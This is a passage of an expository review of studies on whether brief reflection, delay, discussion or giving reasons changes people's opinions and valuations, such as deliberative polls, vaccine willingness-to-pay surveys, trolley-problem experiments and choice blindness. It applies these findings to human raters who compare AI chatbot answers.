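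Most of the movement came from people hardening the views they already had. Only 8% of the initial opponents crossed to the other side of the scale. Among initial opponents, 37% of those who wrote replies became more opposed, compared with 24% of those in the control group, so about two-thirds of the hardening might have happened anyway. The researchers interpret the rest as clarification, in which people find out where they really stand. That may be right, since the participants could give more reasons for their positions, but we would expect the same result if people used the exercise to collect arguments for their own side.

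Other attempts to make people reflect alone have had mixed results. In 2008, Schneiderhan and Khan found that writing an essay didn't change people's attitudes. In 2011, Fournier and colleagues found that survey questions covering several aspects of an issue made people's answers more consistent and reliable. The questions gave people specific points to consider in turn, whereas with a blank page they would have had only what had already come to mind.

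### Were the new opinions better?

The studies above mostly measure whether opinions changed. A stricter test is whether people learned something and whether the learning was what changed them. Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014), in *Small Differences that Matter*, found that these can come apart. In 2012, they had 122 students in Geneva discuss for 75 minutes whether long-term foreign residents should be able to vote and stand for office. There was no briefing and there were no experts. The only difference between groups was how the moderator opened the discussion:

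- In some groups, everyone began by taking a position and justifying it.
- In others, people only introduced themselves and took no position at the start.
- In the remaining groups, people first talked about relevant values, principles and facts, and took a position after about 40 minutes.

Students rated the proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. The table shows the average size of the changes, whichever way people moved, and the net change for each format:

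| How the discussion opened | Average size of change | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a position | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| Introductions only | 1.83 | −1.37 |
| Reflecting on values and facts | 1.20 | 0.07 |

Opinions moved most in the groups that began with introductions, the only groups whose members learned no new facts. Their discussions also contained fewer relevant points than those of the groups that began with positions. In the groups that began with introductions, the direction people moved in depended heavily on what the other members had thought beforehand, which suggests that they were conforming. Baccaro and colleagues found no such clear relationship in the other two formats.

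The groups that were told to reflect first did not have clearly better discussions. About 15% of their contributions had no real content, compared with 7% in the groups that began with positions and 16% in those that began with introductions. The researchers suspect that a moderator's instruction to reflect isn't enough to make people reflect. The experiment had only four groups for each format. Some of the movement in every row must also be ordinary inconsistency, which the experiment couldn't measure because no group simply answered twice. Still, the results give a clear reason not to treat a large shift as a sign of good deliberation.

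Full deliberative polls provide more information, and their participants usually know more at the end. Researchers disagree about whether this knowledge changes their opinions. Baccaro and colleagues describe an analysis by Luskin and others in which learning was an important driver of change. They also describe an analysis of a Europe-wide poll in which nothing reliably predicted who would change their mind.

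Another possible sign of improvement is that people's rankings become easier to combine. Suppose towns can keep all their tax revenue, share it voluntarily or be forced to share it. These options form a line, and someone who most wants to keep everything would normally put voluntary sharing second and forced sharing last. When everyone's ranking fits the same line, majority votes can't go in circles, with the first option beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. Farrar and colleagues report that, across thirteen issues in deliberative polls, the share of people whose rankings fitted a common line rose by an average of 10 percentage points. In New Haven, too, discussion brought rankings closer to a common line, mainly on tax sharing. People may have come to understand how the options were related. But they might also have picked up the order used in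 the briefing, and a different briefing might have led them to a different order.

*Deliberative Distortions?* tests more directly for social pressure. It compares people's opinions with what it calls full-consideration attitudes, which are almost the same as idealized preferences and just as impossible to observe. The study therefore looks for three patterns that could be signs of movement in the wrong direction:

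- Homogenization means that opinions within a group become more alike. The imaginary group whose members drifted toward the average would show this clearly, because the spread of its opinions would shrink by a quarter.
- Polarization means that a group's average moves toward whichever end of the scale it was already nearer.
- Domination means that the group moves toward the views of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education.

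Across 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, the study found that none of these patterns was strong or routine. Opinions had a faint tendency to become more alike, and groups were slightly more likely to move away from the extremes than toward them. Fishkin co-wrote the study and has an interest in the method's success, but the number of groups is large and the tests could have produced results unfavorable to the method.

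These tests are not designed to detect a slanted briefing. Every group in a poll reads the same material and hears the same experts, so if these favour one side, all the groups could shift together without becoming more uniform or deferring to their advantaged members. The Dallas results are somewhat reassuring, because opinions moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which a simple partisan slant wouldn't produce. A better test would be to have separate committees write briefings on the same issue, assign the briefings to groups at random, and compare the groups' final opinions.

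Results also depend on how a forum is organized. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations*, a meta-analysis of forums like these, links weaker improvements in participants' reasoning, and sometimes declines, to votes, strategic involvement by interest groups and a high impact on policy. Telling people that their answers will matter may encourage them to think harder, but also to argue for their side.

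### From a weekend to five minutes

A deliberative poll lasts a weekend, but each question gets little of that time. In Dallas, each of the five topics had at least one small-group session and one session with experts, for a total of about 15 hours. That averages 19 minutes for each of the 47 proposals, which still counts as short reflection and isn't far from the five minutes we might give an AI rater.

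The larger difference is what happens during those minutes. Someone in Dallas who supported bonds for newborns heard what the bonds would cost, met people who opposed them, and could ask an expert questions. A rater who looks at the same two chatbot answers for five more minutes gets none of this. It would therefore be a mistake to use the poll's 0.7 or 1.1 points out of 10 to estimate how much private reflection would change the rater's choice. The Singapore and German experiments are better guides to this, and they found little movement, apart from some hardening of existing views and perhaps more confidence.

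Private thought might still help an AI rater more than it helps someone with an opinion on immigration. The café rater can reread answer A and notice that it never mentions money, whereas people who reconsider their views on voting rights usually haven't missed anything that they could find by thinking again. But if the rater needs to know how often new cafés fail, rereading won't help.

The New Haven results suggest that information and discussion matter most on questions people haven't considered before. Few raters have considered how a chatbot should talk to would-be café owners, so their choices could be quite easy to move. It would then be important to check the facts and arguments that developers show them, because raters with few views of their own would be less able to resist misleading ones.

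## What changes when people are given a night to think?

Economists often want to know what people would pay for something that no shop sells, such as cleaner air or a vaccine that hasn't reached their country. In one method, called contingent valuation, an interviewer describes the good, names a price and asks whether the person would pay it. Each person hears a randomly chosen price, so economists can see how demand falls as the price rises. The interview usually takes one visit, and people may spend only a few minutes on the price question.

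Since the early 1990s, some researchers have tested whether a few minutes of reflection are enough by splitting their sample into two groups. One group answers right after hearing a description, and the other hears the same description but answers the next day. Ordinary inconsistency, which a retest baseline measures, should affect both groups equally. The comparison shows only the net change, though, because nobody knows what each person in the overnight group would have said at once. This field also has an advantage over deliberative polls, because researchers can sometimes offer people what was described and compare what they said with what they do.

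### Four vaccine surveys

In the largest test, Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, combined surveys from four countries about new cholera and typhoid vaccines:

| Place | People | Vaccine | Fall in the average amount people would pay for their own dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolkata, India | 559 | Cholera | 12–41% |
| Kolkata, India | (same survey) | Typhoid | 28–31% |
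| Matlab, Bangladesh | 591 | Cholera | 35–68% |
| Beira, Mozambique | 991 | Cholera | about 30% |
| Hue, Vietnam | 400 | Cholera | 105% |
| Hue, Vietnam | (same survey) | Typhoid | 60% |

The ranges come from different ways of asking and calculating, and in Matlab also from two areas with different health services. The 105% fall is from Hue, where the estimated value of the cholera vaccine dropped from $1.90 to slightly below zero. The average fall was 41%, or 36% without the 105% figure.

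The direction of the change is more certain than its size. In Kolkata, these shares of people said they would buy the typhoid vaccine:

| Price | Answered at once | Answered the next day |
|---|---|---|
| $0.22 | 91% | 88% |
| $0.56 | 86% | 69% |
| $1.11 | 63% | 52% |
| $11.11 | 20% | 9% |

The average amount people would pay is the area under this demand curve. If we assume that everyone would take a free vaccine and join the points with straight lines, the average is $5.07 for people who answered at once and $3.86 for those given a night to think, a fall of 24%. But about four-fifths of each area lies between $1.11 and $11.11, where the interviewers tried no prices, so the size of the fall depends on the shape we assume for the curve there.

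In 16 of 20 comparisons across Kolkata and Matlab, fewer people in the overnight group said yes. Only two of the differences were statistically significant individually, but when Cook and colleagues pooled the prices, they found a significant fall in yes answers in every model.

Dale Whittington, a co-author, had found similar falls in Nigeria in 1992, of 37% for public water taps and 32% for private connections. A year later, a study of sanitation in Ghana found no robust effect. Time to think lowered offers for a sewer connection only among households that already had piped water.

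### What people did overnight

People in the four vaccine surveys reported thinking about the question for a median of 20 minutes and a mean of 37. By that measure, many of them reflected only briefly. But they also slept, spent time away from the interviewer and talked to other people. Across the four sites, 69% consulted someone in their household and 23% consulted someone outside it. The interviewers had encouraged these conversations, so the surveys don't measure the effect of private thought alone.

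The extra time spent thinking doesn't seem to have mattered much in itself. Within the overnight group, people who reported thinking for longer were no less willing to buy.

### Why did people offer less?

Cook and colleagues suggest seven explanations, and several could be true at once. For example, people may say yes to please the interviewer, then find it easier to decide against the vaccine once the interviewer has left. Donfouet, Cook and Jeanty (2014), in *The economic value of improved air quality in urban Africa*, tested this explanation in Douala, Cameroon. They asked 496 heads of household whether they would pay a surcharge on their electricity bill for a programme to reduce illness from air pollution. A night to think lowered the average offer by nearly a quarter. Another group answered at once but sealed their answers in an envelope. If politeness had been inflating the offers,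 secrecy should have lowered them, but it raised them markedly. Politeness therefore doesn't seem to explain the fall in Douala.

People may also forget their other expenses while a visitor spends half an hour describing a vaccine. If they remember those expenses overnight, demand should fall more at high prices than at low ones. In Kolkata and Beira, but not in Matlab, Cook and colleagues found this pattern in the number of vaccines people would buy for their households. The interviewers had already reminded everyone in Kolkata about their budgets, so if this explanation is right, a reminder isn't enough to make people fully consider their other expenses.

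Talking to family probably didn't cause the fall. People who had discussed the decision were, if anything, keener to buy, and the fall was generally larger when the researchers excluded these people. This evidence is weak because people chose whether to talk, and those who liked the idea may have been more likely to discuss it.

Answering strategically should also have raised the offers, because someone who wants the option of a vaccine later has a reason to exaggerate now, so that a manufacturer will supply it. In Nigeria, informal group interviews found no sign that people had used the extra time to plan their answers. Only 6% of people in Kolkata and 2% in Hue used other sources, so new information can't explain much either, although relatives may have told them things they didn't know.

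Limited attention is a better explanation for the drop in willingness to pay in Hue than at the other sites. People in Hue made six choices between vaccines that differed in type, effectiveness, duration and price, and having a night to think let them study the options at their own pace. But willingness to pay also fell in Kolkata and Matlab, where people answered a single yes-or-no question about buying a vaccine for themselves.

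The remaining explanation is that people discovered what they wanted. In some places they became more certain. In Kolkata, 86% of the overnight group were very certain of their answer about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those who answered at once, though there was no difference for typhoid. But uncertainty can't explain the whole fall, because the fall remained when Cook and colleagues dropped everyone who was unsure.

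At the two lowest prices in Kolkata and Matlab, the share of people who said yes fell in seven of eight comparisons after they had a night to think. Less random answering alone doesn't explain this. Random answers pull the share toward 50%, so removing them should lower it at high prices but raise it at low ones, where most people say yes. People seem to have become less willing to buy, but we can't tell from these surveys how far that was because they remembered their budgets, discovered a preference or just lost interest in a product that nobody was describing to them any more.

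### Did people answer more consistently?

In Hue, Cook, Whittington and colleagues also checked respondents' answers for mistakes, such as choosing differently when shown the same pair of vaccines again, or preferring a more expensive vaccine to a cheaper one that was otherwise the same. *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* reports that 22 of the 200 people who answered at once made at least one such mistake, compared with 14 of the 200 who had a night to think. This difference could easily be chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.16).

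The two groups also differed in education. Of those who answered at once, 26% had been to university, compared with 11% of the overnight group. Better-educated people made fewer mistakes and generally offered more, so this difference may have hidden some of the improvement in consistency and exaggerated the fall in offers.

The interviewers let the people who had answered at once revise their choices overnight. The number who turned down both vaccines every time fell from 37 to 34. In the group that had the night to think before answering, it was 56. This suggests that people stick to an answer once they have given it, although the difference in education between the groups may also have played a part. If the same is true of AI feedback, asking raters to reconsider a label would change less than asking them to wait before giving one. In Nigeria, however, people who had already answered lowered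 their offers the next day.

Time to think also removed a framing effect in a 1999 Philippine survey about sanitation. People who answered at once offered more when the interviewer opened with a higher price, but those who had time to think did not. This is better evidence of improved answers than a fall in offers, because the opening price shouldn't affect what sanitation is worth to anyone.

Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, asked 111 students in London, in three groups of 37, about a yearly donation to protect African elephants, and gave some of them seven to ten days to consider it. The amount that the median student was definitely sure of paying hardly changed, at £5.66 without the delay and £4.73 with it, but the amount they thought they had a 25% chance of paying fell from £49.23 to £26.65.

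Svedsater's remaining group answered at once, but first said whether they agreed with seven statements, such as that they couldn't afford to pay much or that poachers should bear the cost. This made no significant difference to their offers. Considering relevant points for a minute or two apparently didn't change people's answers the way a week to think did, although a group of 37 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

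In a Swedish study, *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health*, Veldwijk, Viberg Johansson and colleagues asked 613 people aged 50 to 64 which unexpected findings from a genetic test they would want to hear about. Some answered at once, and their choices showed what looks like a plain misunderstanding. Others had to wait seven days before choosing. They chose more consistently but were no more certain.

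The researchers' model put 34% of the people who answered at once in a class that seemed to want information about diseases they were unlikely to get and couldn't prevent. Veldwijk and colleagues think these people had misread the question and were choosing the disease they would rather have. The model found no such class among the people who waited, and 72% of them said they had reread the information.

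Correcting a misreading counts as an improvement under any account of idealized preferences. But a quarter of the people in the waiting group never came back to make their choices. Although they resembled the others in age, sex and education, they may have been less careful, and careless readers are most likely to misread a question. The waiting period may have removed some of these readers from the sample instead of helping them understand the question.

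### Workshops and unfamiliar goods

Some economists replace the interview with a workshop, where people can question a moderator and talk to each other before they name a price. In *Valuing the non-market benefits of wild goose conservation*, MacMillan, Philip and colleagues (2002) invited 52 people in Scotland to two one-hour meetings a week apart. Participants kept a diary in between, and some visited a library or a bird reserve. The researchers compared them with people who answered the same question in an interview.

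On average, interviewees were sure they would pay £15.29 a year in extra tax. Workshop participants were sure of only £3.67 at the end of the first meeting and £4.49 after the second. Most of the difference therefore existed before anyone had a week to think. It could have come from the discussion, the extra information or the sealed envelopes that only the workshops used.

The average changed little during the week, although 20% of participants raised the amount they were sure of paying and 17% lowered it. One man offered less after watching a programme about tigers, which he decided mattered more to him than geese. MacMillan and colleagues had no group that simply answered twice, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

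Workshop participants were also less certain of their answers than interviewees, the opposite of what happened in Kolkata. Certainty in an interview may not mean much, since one person admitted avoiding the "uncertain" options for fear of making the interview longer.

Offers are sometimes higher after a workshop. Lienhoop and MacMillan (2007), in *Contingent Valuation*, asked people in Iceland about hydroelectric schemes in a wilderness area. Those who wanted the schemes offered an average of 21,326 krona after a group discussion in a workshop, compared with 6,377 krona in an interview. The researchers suggest that workshop participants had read the information properly, while many interviewees only leafed through it. They judged 47% of interviewees to be disengaged, compared with 6% of workshop participants. But they approached interviewees in parks and an airport, and only 31 people in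 the whole study said what they would pay.

People may be more likely to change their answers when the subject is unfamiliar. In *Contingent Valuation*, a separate study with the same main title, MacMillan, Hanley and Lienhoop (2006) asked people to value two projects over several rounds, with information, time to think and group discussion. One project would reintroduce red kites, a bird of prey, and the other would supply electricity from wind power. The average offer changed significantly for the kites, which were unfamiliar to participants, but not for wind power, which was familiar. Kites and wind power differ in many other ways, so two projects can't establish a rule. But the result fits the New Haven deliberative poll, where opinions changed on tax sharing but hardly at all on the much-discussed airport.

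### Is a lower offer a better one?

Hypothetical offers are usually higher than real payments, a gap called hypothetical bias. MacMillan and colleagues cite studies in which people offered between two and ten times what they later paid. So when a night to think lowers people's offers, it seems to bring them closer to what they would actually pay. Cook and colleagues suspect that this happened in the vaccine surveys, but they couldn't check because they had no real vaccine to sell.

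A lower offer isn't always more accurate. Suppose the real value is $10. A 40% cut brings a first offer of $20 down to $12, which is much closer, but it also brings an accurate first offer of $10 down to $6. Some hypothetical answers are accurate to begin with. In Kerala, India, a survey predicted fairly well which households would connect to a new water supply.

Even when the average offer moves closer to the truth, individuals may not have thought better, since a researcher could get the same average by multiplying every immediate offer by 0.6. To show that reflection improved people's judgment, a study would need to find that their later answers predicted more accurately who would buy. A general fall in offers also wouldn't show which of two chatbot answers a rater would prefer after a night's sleep, because lowering the value of both by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged.

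Real payments are an imperfect standard too. Onwujekwe, Hanson and Fox-Rushby (2005), in *Do divergences between stated and actual willingness to pay signify the existence of bias*, compared what people in Nigeria said they would pay for mosquito nets with what they did when the nets went on sale. As the title suggests, a gap between the two need not mean the original answer was biased, since someone might truly want a net when asked but have no cash when the nets go on sale.

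*The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment* (Tilley, Logar and Günther, 2016) compared both immediate and overnight answers with later behaviour in South Africa. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had done this. The municipality that includes Durban had installed toilets that collect urine separately in its rural areas, but many households disliked them. The researchers planned to pay people to use the toilets and carry the urine to a collection point. They asked 803 people to choose between versions of the scheme with different payments, walking times and numbers of trips, and gave 177 of them 24 hours to decide. Then they ran the scheme with the same households.

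Here, people usually accept too little because they underestimate how much trouble the work will be. Both groups' answers were far below the payment they later turned out to need, and the overnight group's were even further below it. If a night helped people remember how much trouble the work involves, the overnight group's answers should have been closer to that payment.

This is only one study, of an unusual task that nobody had tried before. A night's thought can help people remember their household budget, but not what it is like to carry 20 litres of urine for half an hour. They may have spent the time thinking about the money. Still, this was the only one of these experiments to compare both groups with real behaviour, and the answers people gave after a night's thought were further from it.

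## Can brief reflection leave judgments unchanged or make them worse?

In the South African study, giving people a night to think moved their answers further from what they later did. Those answers were about payment for work, whereas people who rate AI responses often make judgments closer to right and wrong, such as whether a chatbot should be kind or candid. Experiments on moral judgment are the closest match to that kind of rating.

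In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and find their reasons afterwards. If Haidt is right, a rater who reflected for five more minutes would mostly come up with a better defence of the answer they already preferred.

### Two minutes with a good argument

Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in 2012 with a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, secretly and with contraception. The story leaves out the usual harms, but most readers still condemn the pair, some even after they run out of reasons. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding, which *Reasons or Rationalisations* defines as keeping a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it.

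The 142 participants read either a strong or a weak argument that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because of the risk of birth defects, which contraception removed in this case. The weak one was that the pair had added to the amount of love in the world. Some participants answered at once and others had two minutes to think. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only among those who had time to think. If that result holds, reflection did more than make people more lenient: it helped them tell a good argument from a bad one, which would be a sign of improvement.

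Later experiments haven't confirmed this. Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the test with 347 Czech and Slovak students in Brno. Acceptability ratings on a seven-point scale were 0.15 points higher after the strong argument than after the weak one when students answered at once, and 0.14 points higher when they waited two minutes. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports a second replication with 717 students, in which the strong argument had a very small effect and two minutes of thought again did not increase it.

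The replications don't rule out a benefit on other questions. In the first, 65% of students gave one of the two lowest ratings, so most of them had probably made up their minds before they read any argument. They also answered on their phones after a lecture, and nobody knows whether they spent the two minutes reflecting.

In another well-known result from the 2012 paper, people who first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers seemed more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to reproduce this result, and both failed.

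### Does thinking push moral judgments in one direction?

The puzzle experiment tested Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, according to which slow thinking leads people to favour the best overall outcome, while quick intuitions lead them to favour rules such as "do not kill". Researchers usually test the theory with hypothetical cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you have to push someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing the person.

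*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies of dilemmas like these, with 14,003 participants. Some researchers encouraged people to think, for example with instructions or a delay, while others made thinking harder with time limits, memory tasks or tiredness. On average, people who were better able to think were 0.06 standard deviations more willing to accept the sacrifice, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If half of people would normally accept it, a shift of that size would add about two people in every 100. When Rehren corrected for studies that probably went unpublished, the estimate fell to −0.02.

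An average change near zero could still include large changes in opposite directions. The effect also depends on what people think about. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues with 917 participants in total. The researchers asked some people to think about reasons for their answers and others to trust their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms in all three experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking weakens people's attachment to rules. The extra time they took didn't explain the difference. In the third experiment, another group thought carefully about their intuitions and showed no similar increase.

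Time may matter more when people divide money. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, 1,500 participants favoured equal shares more under time pressure and a larger total more after a delay. But their views on transactions that many people find repugnant stayed the same. We can't tell from the experiment which answers about money were better, because choosing between equality and a larger total is a matter of values.

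### Does careful thought bring people closer to experts?

One way to decide which answers are better is to compare them with the considered judgments of experts. Some philosophers relied on this standard when surveys showed that the public disagreed with them about famous thought experiments. They replied that people had answered too quickly and would reach the same conclusions as philosophers if they thought carefully.

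Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested this reply in *On Second Thought*, using five experiments with about 1,800 people. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Philosophers mostly agree that she doesn't know the time, while the public is divided. The other cases also concerned knowledge, belief or what a name refers to, so none was a moral question.

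The researchers tried four ways of making people think harder:

- a delay of 40 to 60 seconds before they could answer
- a promise of double pay for the "right" answer
- a warning that they would have to explain their answer in detail
- a mathematical puzzle to put them in an analytical frame of mind

Only one of 18 comparisons with people who simply answered showed a clear difference, which is about what we would expect from chance. In that comparison, from the second experiment, the promise of extra pay moved people away from the philosophers' view of the clock. Kneer and colleagues also count a difference among people who expected to explain their answers, but it was not statistically significant in their own test (p = 0.15). People who chose to take longer gave much the same answers as people who were quick.

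The experiments could have missed small effects, and a minute alone with a short story allows only limited reflection. Some defenders of the philosophers' standard mean a conversation in which someone varies the example and draws out its implications, which Kneer and colleagues didn't test. The public may also have reflected well and still disagreed with philosophers, because philosophers have learned to use "know" unusually strictly.

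Using experts' answers as the standard creates a different problem if those answers depend on how the question is asked. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave trolley problems and versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other ways of describing each case. These participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley problem was 98 seconds, compared with 49 seconds in the other group.

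The wording of the disease problem strongly affected philosophers' choices. When the first version they saw described deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Reflection didn't detectably shrink the gap for either group.

The order of the trolley problems also affected people's judgments. When they judged the switch first, 24% gave flipping it and pushing someone the same moral rating, compared with 45% when they judged the push first. Philosophers who specialized in ethics were no less affected by order, and neither were those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

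Reflection did lead people to draw more distinctions between the cases. Among those who took the extra time, 39% gave both trolley problems the same rating, compared with 54% of the others. But the order in which they saw the cases influenced them just as much. Anyone who wants to use experts' considered judgments as the standard would therefore have to say which order produces the correct judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised that the order effect persisted, and they still suspect that the leading specialists on these problems would resist it. An online survey may not show what philosophers conclude after months of work on a paper.

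### Arguments and counterexamples

New arguments can change people's moral judgments even when extra time alone does not. In one of a series of online experiments that separated the two effects, about 1,000 people each judged one of the two trolley problems. Some answered at once, some waited two minutes, and others read nine arguments against the usual answer, with or without a two-minute wait. For the switch, waiting alone made no difference, but all the groups that read the arguments found flipping it less acceptable, whether they waited before reading, after reading or not at all. The arguments had no reliable effect on judgments of the push in that experiment, perhaps because people feel more strongly about it.

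In two earlier experiments in the series, with about 800 people each, participants who saw four arguments on each side also moved away from the usual answer about the switch. This makes it less likely that people moved only because a one-sided list showed them which answer the researchers wanted. Participants who saw only arguments for the usual answer didn't move at all, probably because they had already thought of those arguments.

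A single example can have a similar effect. In 2015, Horne, Powell and Hummel presented participants with a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the action that would save the most lives. Most participants had strongly endorsed the principle that we should do whatever saves the most lives, but they became less committed to it after considering the dilemma, and the change lasted for several hours. This resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, although a committed utilitarian would say that participants should have kept the principle and changed their judgment about the case.

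Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people judged moral dilemmas more consistently when they considered two at the same time. By contrast, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, who saw the cases one at a time, gave them the same rating less often when they reflected. Which result is better depends on whether pushing someone really is worse than flipping a switch.

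Longer exposure to arguments can even change what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned 1,332 university students to read about and discuss in class either the ethics of eating meat or another topic. Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Among students whose campus meal receipts the researchers could check, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the other. The students in the meat group thus moved closer to professional ethicists, who are more likely than other academics to think that eating meat is wrong. But these students had heard mainly one side, so the result is better evidence that arguments persuade people than that the students' new opinions were right.

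### When giving reasons spoils a choice

A 1991 study by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler suggests that brief reflection can make judgments worse, whereas in the examples so far it has at worst had no effect. They had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters for *Consumer Reports*, an American product-testing magazine, had ranked from best to nearly worst. Before rating the jams, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the other wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for the students who analysed their reasons and 0.55 for the others.

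In another experiment, Wilson and Schooler gave 243 students information about psychology courses they could take. Some students analysed why they might want to take each course, some considered how every piece of information affected their interest, and others received no special instructions. The first two groups' choices agreed less with the opinions of people who knew the courses than the third group's choices did.

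Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give the ones that are easy to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. A jam's lumps are easier to describe than its flavour, so a person who has to explain a rating may start to care about lumps. The students who considered every detail about the courses seem to have had a different problem. They found something good and something bad about each course, so the courses began to look more alike.

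Agreement with experts is a doubtful standard for judging jam. If a student likes a runny jam that professional tasters dislike, the student hasn't made a mistake. Still, the students who gave no reasons came fairly close to the experts' ratings. Writing reasons therefore seems more likely to have disrupted the other students' judgment than to have revealed unusual tastes they already had.

In a 1993 study, Wilson and colleagues avoided the need for experts by asking people whether they were happy with their choices. About 40 college women picked a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture. Of those who simply chose, 5% took a humorous one, compared with 36% of those who first explained what they liked and disliked about each poster. It is easier to explain why a picture is funny than why a painting is beautiful. About three weeks later, the women who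 had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters. This is stronger evidence of harm than the jam study because the women judged their own choices, but the sample was small.

Studies of other tasks have found similar harm. In 1999, Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict the results of tournament games. Those who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners than those who did not. Because the predictions were checked against the actual results, the difference could not be a matter of taste.

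But explaining one's reasons doesn't always make judgments worse. McMackin and Slovic reported in 2000 that explaining their answers made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating a factual quantity. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn found in 1989 that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about the subject. The basketball result fits that finding less well, unless the self-described experts knew less than they thought.

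None of this means people should stop thinking and trust their gut. In a 2015 study of 399 people, Nieuwenstein and colleagues found that a few minutes of distraction gave no advantage over conscious thought in making complex choices, contrary to what some psychologists had claimed in the 2000s.

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius objects that experiments like the jam study test only one kind of reflection. According to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, she argues that analysing reasons isn't especially important for good decisions, and that people should instead use reflection to fit their values and needs into a coherent whole. For example, a student choosing a poster might ask which one would suit a room shared with a friend for a year, without trying to explain why Monet is pleasing. The distinction is fair, but a researcher who asks a rater to "explain your choice" is asking for the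 kind of reflection that did harm in those experiments.

### When thought makes opinions more extreme

People can also strengthen their initial opinion of something just by thinking about it, without being asked for reasons. In 1973, Sadler and Tesser had people listen to a supposed partner who came across as either likable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likable one more and the unpleasant one less than the distracted group did, even though they had learned nothing more about either.

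Abraham Tesser's explanation was that people's existing opinions guide what comes to mind. Someone who dislikes the partner remembers the rude remarks and may reinterpret a neutral one as a sneer. In a 1977 experiment with Christopher Leone, men's opinions about football and women's opinions about fashion became more extreme when they thought about them, which suggests that people need to know something about a subject before they can elaborate on it. Tesser also argued that the effect is smaller when the object is in front of you, because it is harder to misremember.

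This kind of drift should be weaker for the café rater, who can reread both answers, than it was for people who had heard a voice once. It also doesn't change which side a person favors, so, like the extra confidence in the Singapore study, it would matter mainly where labels record how strong a preference is.

The partner's true character was not part of the experiment, so even experts could not tell whether a stronger dislike of the partner was more accurate. But when a few minutes of reflection make one person more favourable and another more hostile to the same thing, at least one of them is probably becoming less accurate.

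### Defending a choice that someone else made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than 26% of these swaps. They usually went on to explain why they had preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

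The trick also works on moral opinions. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with 12 statements about moral principles or current issues. The researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements, so that each participant's answers to them now supported the opposite view, and asked participants to discuss their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had first said.

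Such explanations can change what people later prefer. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues showed participants the same pairs of faces again, and participants became more likely to choose the face they had wrongly believed they chose the first time. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to political questions and found that their opinions were still different a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same result.

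The opinions people reported a week later were reflective preferences, but they began with a false belief about what the person had first said, so no account of idealized preferences gives us a reason to trust them more than the first answers. Choice blindness doesn't show that the first answers were meaningless, because people noticed some of the changes, and those with better analytical skills corrected more of them in the 2018 study.

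Raters could face the same problem without being tricked. Suppose the café rater clicks on A instead of B by mistake, and the next screen asks why A was better. The rater may write a sensible paragraph about A's encouraging tone and then prefer encouraging answers for the rest of the afternoon. Researchers have since tried a version of the photograph trick on people who compare AI answers.

### When a few more minutes help

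Reflection seems to help when it raises a relevant consideration that the person had missed and can recognize as important. The trolley arguments did this for judgments about the switch, and rereading did it for people in the Swedish study who had probably misunderstood the genetic-test questions. Five minutes of reflection could do the same for the café rater. An accountant's view is a fair standard for the question of money.

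Pausing to reflect without anything new to consider usually doesn't change people's answers, especially when they start with a strong reaction. It also does little to reduce the influence of wording or order. The philosophers studied were still influenced even when told to imagine other versions of the scenario.

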